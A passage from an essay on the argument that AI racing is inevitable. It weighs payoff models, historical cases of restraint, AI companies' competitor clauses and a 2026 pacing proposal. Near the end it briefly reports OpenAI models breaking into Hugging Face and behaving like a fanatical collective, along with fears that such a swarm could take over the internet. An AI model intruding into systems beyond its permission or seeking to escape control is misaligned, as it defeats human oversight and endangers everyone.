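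The paper first lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of the added dangers of war and of losing control. It then lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because finishing first may not bring lasting dominance. A lead of one generation of AI might not be enough to defeat a nuclear power, and a longer lead is hard to keep when a rival's spies can steal the finished model. Finally, it raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and could bring benefits of its own. Our payoffs now look like this:

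| | The rival doesn't race | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We don't race | 5 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

If the rival doesn't race, we get 5 by holding back and 3 by racing, so we should hold back. If the rival races, we get 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so we should race. This is a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt. Each side wants to do what the other does, and both prefer that neither races.

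Holding back can be the better choice even if we aren't certain the rival will do the same. If *r* is the chance that it does, holding back gives us 5*r*, and racing gives us 3*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*. Holding back is therefore better if *r* is above one in three. Katzke and Futerman use a similar table in which mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. This is why they think an agreement could hold even if inspections were far from perfect.

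*Against racing to AGI* warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, so the one-in-three threshold is only an illustration. The order is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence would bring permanent dominance will put racing alone back at 4 or higher, and someone who expects an agreement to collapse won't raise mutual restraint to 5. If both are right, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma again.

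Even in the final table, racing is the better choice against a rival that is certain to race (*q* = 1). The paper takes no position on whether one should race in that case, partly because extinction could be much worse than losing, and partly because, in its view, no actual rival is certain to race. So it doesn't refute the reframing for *q* = 1.

### A leader that can afford to wait

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad losing control would have to be before restraint served a country's own interests. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a country that pauses has no chance of losing control but moves more slowly. They measure the harm of losing control relative to the value of winning safely, and find four possible situations, depending on that harm and how far ahead one country is.

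One case of the model has two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, both with a fairly clear idea of what winning requires. By the model's formulas, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses if the other does, as in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that including risks such as misuse and misalignment in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

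The threshold of 1.6 is surprisingly low. By the forum post's reasoning, a 15% risk would deter a country only if losing control were almost six times as bad as winning is good. The thresholds differ because, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, if both countries pause, one of them still wins eventually, without any risk. Pausing in this model is more like slow, perfectly safe development than a halt, so restraint looks more attractive than it would if nobody won.

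In the fourth situation, one country has a clear lead. Suppose it would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike, and that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best by pausing, and the country behind does best by racing, since cutting corners is its only real hope of winning. The leader still wins 62% of the time, with no risk of losing control, and the other country wins 38% of the time, with a 15% risk. A lone pause by the leader, which is what people usually fear for the US, therefore keeps the total risk under 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

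Here a safer builder lowers the total risk by using up some of its lead. The result assumes that a slow project can be made perfectly safe, which nobody knows how to do. It also assumes that the leader will let its chance of losing the race rise from 12% to 38% in return for a safer world.

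## Earlier uses of the argument: the slave trade, nuclear weapons and biological weapons

Real governments have had to guess what their rivals would do, whereas a leader in a model can know its chance of still winning if it holds back. Governments also heard the inevitability claim long before anyone applied it to AI. British politicians used it in the 1790s to defend the slave trade, and people made it again about atomic, hydrogen and biological weapons. In each case one can ask whether others would have gone ahead, whether taking part reduced the harm, whether anyone tried another option, and what happened afterwards.

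### Pitt's answer

On 2 April 1792 William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to abolish the British trade in slaves from Africa. The prime minister, William Pitt, spoke in support. Few speakers had defended the trade itself. But according to the House of Commons' *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*, printed that year, Pitt thought many were influenced by an objection people seldom stated outright, that giving up Britain's share would do little good if other countries kept theirs. He imagined his opponents calling themselves friends of humanity and then adding that the French and the Dutch would not abolish the trade.

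Pitt replied that people ought to be extremely sure of this prediction before using it to justify continuing to take part in an evil. If the trade was even a thousandth as criminal as he believed, he argued, Britain should give it up whatever others did. Other countries could make the same argument about Britain with more justice, since it was more deeply involved than any of them, had studied the evidence at length and still hadn't stopped. He compared countries that each waited for the rest to a man who waits for a river to run dry before he crosses it. He added that, on his opponents' own principle, Britain would have to answer for the other countries' crimes as well as its own.

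He then predicted that France could hardly take over the trade, because slaves had revolted in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), which used to take three-quarters of the slaves that French colonies bought. He thought the Portuguese, Dutch and Spanish would not want to expand much and would struggle to find the money, since buying another 30,000 or 40,000 people would cost them at least a million and a half pounds.

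The Commons voted by 230 to 85 for gradual abolition instead, according to the notes in an edition of speeches by Wilberforce and Pitt, and British ships went on carrying slaves for another fifteen years. Denmark had just decided to phase out its own trade. Its ministers expected Britain and France to abolish theirs soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. They were far too optimistic about the date, but this expectation helped persuade Denmark to stop first.

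The argument recurred in debates over the slave trade. In 1794 Sir William Young said that the other nations of Europe would pursue the trade if Britain abandoned it, according to Masonic Periodicals. In 1805 another member said that everyone in the House knew "it would go into other hands", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

Lord Grenville (1807), then prime minister, rejected the argument that Britain might as well continue the slave trade because other countries would take it over. In *Slave Trade Abolition Bill*, he said that a man might as well rob someone because he knew that bandits were ready to do it. Glover later made a similar comparison with torturers. Grenville thought the argument failed even apart from morality, because the United States was about to ban the trade, the British navy was blockading the French islands, and Portugal had neither the buyers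 nor the capital.

A month later Sir Charles Pole told the Commons that "the enemy", meaning France, would immediately take up the slave trade and use it to strengthen its navy. Sir Philip Francis replied that he wouldn't mind if the whole French navy joined in, because the trade killed so many sailors. Pole wanted to delay abolition until 1812, but Hansard reports that the House voted against him by 175 to 17.

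### What the other traders did

SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* gives estimates of how many captives left Africa under each flag. These are its figures in thousands, rounded.

| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–25 | 1826–50 | 1851–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 749 | 284 | 0 | 0 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673 | 1,161 | 1,300 | 9 |
| Spain and Uruguay | 6 | 168 | 401 | 216 |
| France | 433 | 136 | 68 | 0 |
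| United States | 67 | 110 | 2 | under 1 |
| Netherlands, Denmark and Baltic | 80 | 19 | under 1 | 0 |
| All flags | 2,009 | 1,877 | 1,771 | 226 |

Pole was right that somebody would take up the trade, but he named the wrong country. French ships carried far fewer people than before, as Pitt had expected. Pitt and Grenville were badly wrong about Portugal and Spain. The Portuguese and Brazilian trade almost doubled, and the Spanish trade grew from nearly nothing to 400,000 people in 25 years. Pitt thought these traders would lack capital, but some of it came from Britain. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative notes that British and American merchants supplied them with ships and with goods to exchange for captives.

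Abolition probably spared a great many people, though nobody can say exactly how many. The whole slave trade was only 12% smaller in 1826–50 than in 1776–1800, but the right comparison is with what would have happened if Britain and the United States had carried on trading, not with the earlier total. Demand for labour in the Americas grew strongly after 1807. The historian David Eltis, writing in a journal issue that Miller (2009) introduced, thinks that without the campaign against the trade, planters might well have met that demand with enslaved Africans, most of them carried on American and British ships.

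The slave trade's defenders also made a version of the claim to be the safer builder. The member who spoke in 1805 said that nobody could produce a single breach of the latest regulations, and he believed that in seven cases out of ten, ships' surgeons had earned their bounties for keeping deaths low. If he was right, some captives may have been more likely to survive on a British ship than on the ship that replaced it. But safer voyages did nothing for the people whom raiders had killed or seized on land, and Grenville argued that traders' demand for captives led African chiefs into many of their wars.

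Britain not only abstained from the slave trade but also tried to make everyone else stop. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, estimates that over sixty years the navy's West Africa Squadron seized about 1,600 ships and freed 150,000 people. Nearly two million captives left Africa after 1825 alone, so the squadron freed at most about 8% of those shipped. Slavers also exploited loopholes in the treaties by changing flags. Much of the illegal trade sailed under the American flag because the US government wouldn't let other navies search its ships.

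The slave trade collapsed when the buying countries gave it up. Reformers in Brazil forced a clampdown in 1850 while British warships blockaded Rio de Janeiro, and Cuba began to enforce its own ban in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the trade. They estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in total and nearly 2% of its national income each year for sixty years. Its share of the world's sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850, while its competitors went on importing slaves. Opponents of abolition were right that rivals would profit from Britain's restraint. But Britain probably could not have pressed Brazil to stop if it had still been the leading slave trader itself.

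### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists elsewhere soon realized what Hitler might do with it. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Pole who moved to Liverpool in 1939. He first tried to put the thought out of his mind. He later wrote, "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice" (quoted in The Independent). It hadn't occurred to him that he might do it himself. But he came to think that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one, and he joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

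Rotblat was unhappy there and doubted that the Germans were close to a bomb, but he couldn't rule out a shortcut. He overheard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its project long before. He decided his presence was no longer justified, resigned and went back to England, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

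The prediction about Germany was false. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. But the Allies didn't know this at the time, and even a modest chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bombs was a strong reason to act. The argument may have been sound when the project began but no longer so by the time Rotblat left.

The work continued. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test, which took place on 16 July 1945, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Some people defend the bombings by arguing that an invasion would have killed more people. Whether or not that is right, it is a different argument from the one that started the project. The loss of the original reason made very little difference to anyone except Rotblat, because by the end of 1944 the laboratories had staff, momentum and other uses for the weapon.

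The project also helped its next rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of the same British mission as Rotblat, passed the design to Moscow, and the Soviets exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949. They would surely have built a bomb eventually, but Fuchs's information saved them time.

Governments tried international control as an alternative, but only after the bomb existed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the talks failed.

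### "Can the Russians do it?"

After the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered developing a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The commission wrote in a memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, that the bomb could obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more. It asked for advice from the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. The committee met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the weapon. They gave their reasons in two annexes.

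Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and that the United States should never produce such a bomb. In reply to the argument that the Russians might succeed in making one, they wrote that an American project would not deter the Russians from trying. They added that if the Russians ever used the weapon, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

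The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They also proposed conditional restraint, with the United States inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it. The pledge could be checked because any country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would have to test one, and others would probably detect the preparations or the explosion from a distance, as the Americans had just detected the Soviet atomic test. Fermi later said that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

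Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that, when questioned at a government hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer agreed that the annex he signed had opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort. But he said the committee had made clear to the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

On 31 January 1950, President Truman decided to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, and he announced the decision the same day. By the usual account, he met three senior advisers for about seven minutes and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They said yes, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice.

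His question was reasonable, but the answer couldn't settle the matter. The Russians' ability to build the bomb didn't mean that they would build it after a serious offer of a mutual ban, or that an American bomb would make a Russian one any less dangerous. The committee had written about both points three months earlier.

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, with a force of about ten million tons of TNT. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb of the American type. The two countries went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them, though nobody has used one in war since 1945.

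Historians and participants disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint on the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, thought that Truman had missed a chance by never exploring an agreement. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet physicists were already working on the weapon by 1948, before Truman decided to pursue it. This supports Sakharov's view, although it doesn't show how Moscow would have responded to a formal offer.

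Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, thought the disagreement mattered less than people assumed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he concluded that the committee's advice was basically right. He argued that the United States could have waited for signs of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and then built its own without ever being in serious danger, because it had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, including a very powerful one that it tested in 1952.

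York's case for waiting holds even if Stalin would have gone ahead, as long as the United States would have lost little by coming second. Its weakness is that it relies on hindsight. In January 1950 nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work, and Truman couldn't know how long the United States would need to catch up after a late start. Nobody tried the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody can be certain that it would have failed.

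### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He didn't make this conditional on what other countries did. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, explains that he had ordered a thorough review, the first in more than fifteen years. Until then, American doctrine had treated the weapons as a deterrent to a biological attack.

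Giving up biological weapons was fairly easy for the United States because it could threaten nuclear retaliation instead, and Nixon thought the weapons might have consequences that nobody could control. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that it was not in the interest of a country with a huge nuclear arsenal to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. On this view, American research was mainly creating a danger rather than keeping pace with one.

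According to the State Department, Nixon's decision was meant to lead to a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, soon followed. It was signed on 10 April 1972 (Nixon Library, 2023) and took effect in 1975, but it had no inspection system.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, an organization posing as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it had existed.

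People who make the inevitability claim can fairly cite this case. The leading country stopped and its main rival promised to stop, but the rival then built more than ever. Anyone who proposes an AI treaty without inspections should explain why the same thing wouldn't happen again.

Supporters of restraint can also cite the biological weapons case. Nixon gave up the weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and the United States was no less safe for it. Most countries have since joined the convention banning them and seem to have kept to it. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons long before 1969, so the American programme had not prevented the Soviet one. If the United States had carried on, the world would probably have had two large programmes instead of one, each at risk of an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk.

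The inevitability claim was true of the Soviet Union, but it gave the United States little reason to build biological weapons. American nuclear weapons could already deter a Soviet germ attack, and the best argument for an American biological arsenal is that it might have done the same.

Some people in the Soviet programme didn't believe that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said after defecting in 1992 that he had long assumed the Americans had a secret programme. The American order left some room for suspicion, because the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) allowed research into offensive uses of germs where defence planning required it. From outside, such research can look much like preparation for an attack. Some Soviet officials may have used the supposed American programme as a pretext, but inspections would have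 made that harder.

### How far the cases apply to AI

In the debates over the slave trade and the atomic bomb, people predicted their rivals' behaviour badly. Pitt underestimated the Portuguese slave traders, while the Allied scientists overestimated the German physicists. People also tended to make predictions that suited them. Those who wanted to keep the slave trade were sure that others would take it up, and the abolitionists were sure that others couldn't afford to. Both sides could have been more honest about their uncertainty, and a developer who cites China today is likely to have some of the same bias.

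Rivals did take up the slave trade, and the Soviet Union did build hydrogen bombs and biological weapons, as predicted. But accurate predictions didn't settle what to do. In each case people still had to ask whether their own participation would make anything better, and that question often got much less attention.

The slave trade differs from AI in that its harm was certain and its victims had no share in the profits. An AI developer imposes a risk, hopes to benefit nearly everyone, and would die along with everyone else if things went badly enough. A rival's possible gains also differ. Portuguese traders who took over British business became rich, but they didn't gain the power to dominate Britain. If the first superintelligence brought lasting dominance, letting a rival build it first would be a much greater loss than Britain's lost sugar trade.

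Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in that governments feared an enemy might get them first. But a bomb has no goals of its own. A country that built one first had to worry about accidents and its enemies' bombs, but not about its own bomb taking over. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape its makers' control therefore has a reason for restraint that Truman didn't have. On the other hand, a country that came second in the nuclear race could still deter the leader with a few bombs of its own, and it isn't clear that a second superintelligence would offer the same protection.

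Verification would be harder with AI than with hydrogen bombs, because training a dangerous model doesn't produce an explosion that other countries can detect. A data centre, like a biological laboratory, can also pass for something harmless. But the largest AI projects are easier to detect than germ research, because they still need many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, while germ research needs little space and only ordinary equipment.

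Nixon also gave up biological weapons, which the armed forces hardly wanted and nobody could sell. AI companies, by contrast, expect enormous profits, and many of their customers already depend on the products. The slave trade is the better comparison because it was a profitable private business with powerful defenders, and Parliament abolished it only after twenty years of campaigning.

### Why four cases can't give a success rate

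These three cases are a weak basis for concluding that restraint works about half the time and applying that figure to AI. Restraint failed for decades to stop the slave trade but eventually helped to end it, was never tried with the hydrogen bomb, and partly worked with biological weapons.

People remember these cases because something dramatic happened, so they aren't a random sample. Kaufmann and Pape say they studied the British campaign because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Studying a case chosen that way can help explain how such an effort happens, but it is a poor way to learn how often one succeeds. If a government quietly decided not to develop a weapon, and its rivals didn't develop it either, there may be no archive or book about it. Failures can also go unrecorded, such as a proposed ban that nobody took seriously.

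Four cases would be too few to estimate how often restraint works, even if they were drawn at random. If restraint worked in two of them, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7% to about 93%. The cases also aren't independent. The hydrogen bomb grew out of the atomic bomb, and Nixon could give up biological weapons with little military disadvantage because the United States had nuclear weapons.

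The result would also depend on how one scored each case. The Biological Weapons Convention succeeded if measured by how many countries stayed out of biological weapons, but failed if measured by whether the main rival complied. The date matters too, since British abolition looks like a failure if judged in 1830 but a success if judged in 1870.

A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Nixon's decision shows that a great power will sometimes give up a weapon without waiting for its rivals, and the Portuguese and Spanish figures show that rivals won't always follow a good example. Predicting whether China would follow an American pause requires evidence about China itself.

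## Company policies that depend on what competitors do

AI companies have to guess what their rivals will do, as British and American leaders did. Some account for this in their safety rules. A company can reserve the right to lower a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous system without one, which may let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. It can also promise to hold back if its rivals do. This conditional restraint may let all of them stop even though none would stop alone.

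### OpenAI's competitor clause

A *competitor clause* is a term in a company's safety policy that lets it relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a dangerous system without one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, contains a clear example. The framework covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before release. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the "Critical" level, the model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

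The competitor clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in one of these areas if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

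These conditions rule out acting on a rumour or on the fear that a rival is about to do something reckless. But OpenAI itself confirms and judges whether they are met, and being more protective than a rival is easy if the rival has no safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework and, in a later document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, described it as still the foundation of its approach.

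The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. The company wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others follow similar rules. This condition can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

### From "is it safe enough?" to "does it add much?"

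A competitor clause lets a company ask how much its model adds to the danger that others have already created, instead of whether the model is safe enough to release.

Suppose a company won't release any model that has more than a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year. Its new model has a 5% chance unless the company adds expensive safeguards, so it can't release the model without them. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards and the same 5% chance.

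If the danger is that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, a second unguarded model may add little risk, because that person can already use the rival's. The total risk might rise from 5% to 5.2%, for example. The company can then argue that its release adds only 0.2 percentage points, well below its limit.

If the danger is that the model itself escapes and does damage, a second model adds to the risk. If each model has a 5% chance of escaping and the two are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking, so it could apply to both kinds of danger, but OpenAI should find it much harder to show that a second self-improving system does not meaningfully add to the risk.

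Small increases in risk also add up. If ten companies release unguarded models one after another, and each adds 0.2 percentage points, the risk rises from 5% to 7%. Each company takes the others' releases as given and finds its own share too small to matter, like Glover's bandits, who each take single beans.

Even outside emergencies, OpenAI's internal advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The special conditions on the competitor clause don't apply to that decision.

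### Anthropic rewrites its policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of ability unless it had the matching safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a version that separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

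Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on several developers. If one of them paused to add safeguards while others carried on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that he didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

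Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up a firm promise because of a prediction about its competitors, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has acted.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in the announcement. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were a weak argument for action by other companies. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that security good enough to stop the most capable spy agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

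That last reason has little to do with competition, since a company that can't protect its model from spies couldn't do so even without competitors. It could still decide not to build the model, and the original policy implied that it should. Anthropic also considered defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and instead admitted that it might not keep the promise, which was more honest.

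The old promise was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The new version makes that exception the default.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, by which Anthropic means models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

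| What Anthropic must know about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, and to delay as needed until it does |
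| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise about a clear lead resembles the result in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a country far ahead does best by using up some of its lead. The promise about careful rivals is a form of conditional restraint, which companies rarely write into their rules.

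But the list leaves out the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay in that case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the commitments don't apply, and in an update that April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier promise mattered because it meant Anthropic would sometimes have to pause, which any company is already free to do.

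The two companies also handle uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has behaved badly before it may use its clause, so its safeguards stay in place until then. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell. A rival that reveals nothing about its safety work can therefore release Anthropic from those promises, just as a careless one can.

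If Anthropic judges that the danger from systems like its own is high across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that danger is small, its policy requires it to publish what it knows about its rivals and how that affected the decision. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve it. The policy describes the reasoning as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable is an inevitability claim, and the trustees should ask for evidence of it.

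The July version also changed the definition of a highly capable model. If AI tools dramatically sped up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. This affects when the promises to delay can begin. By November, the company had told the Financial Times that part of the policy was now active, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework before its stock market launch").

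### The case for and against such terms

Safeguards also block some legitimate uses. For example, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will block some questions from doctors and students. If anyone can get the same answers from a rival's model, the filter inconveniences honest people and protects hardly anybody. Another argument is that a careless company gains less by cutting corners if it knows that its competitors can respond.

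GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That seems right, because a government that relied on a promise Anthropic was going to break might put off writing a law. But a company can also keep a difficult promise, and critics who had taken the earlier policy seriously expected Anthropic to try.

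According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". If anything, this understates the change, because Anthropic may go ahead before anyone else does if it can't tell whether its competitors are careful.

GovAI also worries that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and it counts this as one of that policy's successes. If Anthropic's strict promises influenced those companies, its decision to loosen them may do so too.

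A company that goes ahead also loses a way to persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would help it do this. A company that announced a halt and explained why would give legislators a powerful reason to listen. Under the present policy, Anthropic might instead publish a report admitting that its models pose significant risks, and release them anyway because competitors would have done the same. Legislators could easily conclude that the risks weren't so bad.

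On the evidence so far, a competitor clause is easiest to defend when it covers misuse, a rival has already released a system with the same ability, and someone outside the company can confirm the release. It is much harder to defend when the danger is that the system escapes, or when the company is only predicting that a rival will be careless.

### A resignation in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He thought researchers could see the dangers clearly but carried on because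 they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He added that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

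One researcher's resignation probably did little to slow Anthropic's work, since the company could give his tasks to someone else. It had much larger side effects, in Glover's sense. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Sanders cited his concerns while promising a bill to ban superintelligence. These effects don't show that resigning will slow AI, but they make it hard to claim that his resignation made no difference.

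Stanciuc sees a trap here rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. If that describes these companies accurately, they should welcome a way to stop together.

### Why an offer to stop tests the reason given

A company that builds AI only because its competitors would build it anyway has no reason to continue once they stop. If it can verify that they have stopped, it also has no reason to fear being cheated. So it should welcome a verifiable halt and work to bring one about. A company that turns one down must have another reason for building AI, such as profit or expected medical benefits, and should defend its project on that ground.

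A company can fail this test by refusing a good offer, but making an offer isn't enough to pass. A company that is 99% sure China will never stop can promise to stop if China does, and see only a 1% chance of having to keep that promise. We learn much more from the promise if the company also tries to make China more likely to stop.

### Three steps for slowing down

The weekend after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

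Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He had seen little value in a pause in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He thought that studying the dangers of advanced AI on that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 were good enough to learn from, and he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

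He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check how it trained its models and whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

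Anthropic committed only to giving the evaluators access. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. So even a sincere company can't just call its competitors and make a deal, as Alder's chief executive could in the invented example.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk, who now heads SpaceX's AI business, both responded favourably to a rival's proposal to slow down. This does not commit either of them to anything, though it may be encouraging given that the two men founded a laboratory in 2015 to beat Google. A company would come closer to a commitment if it named the rivals it was waiting for and said what it would do once they agreed.

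### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

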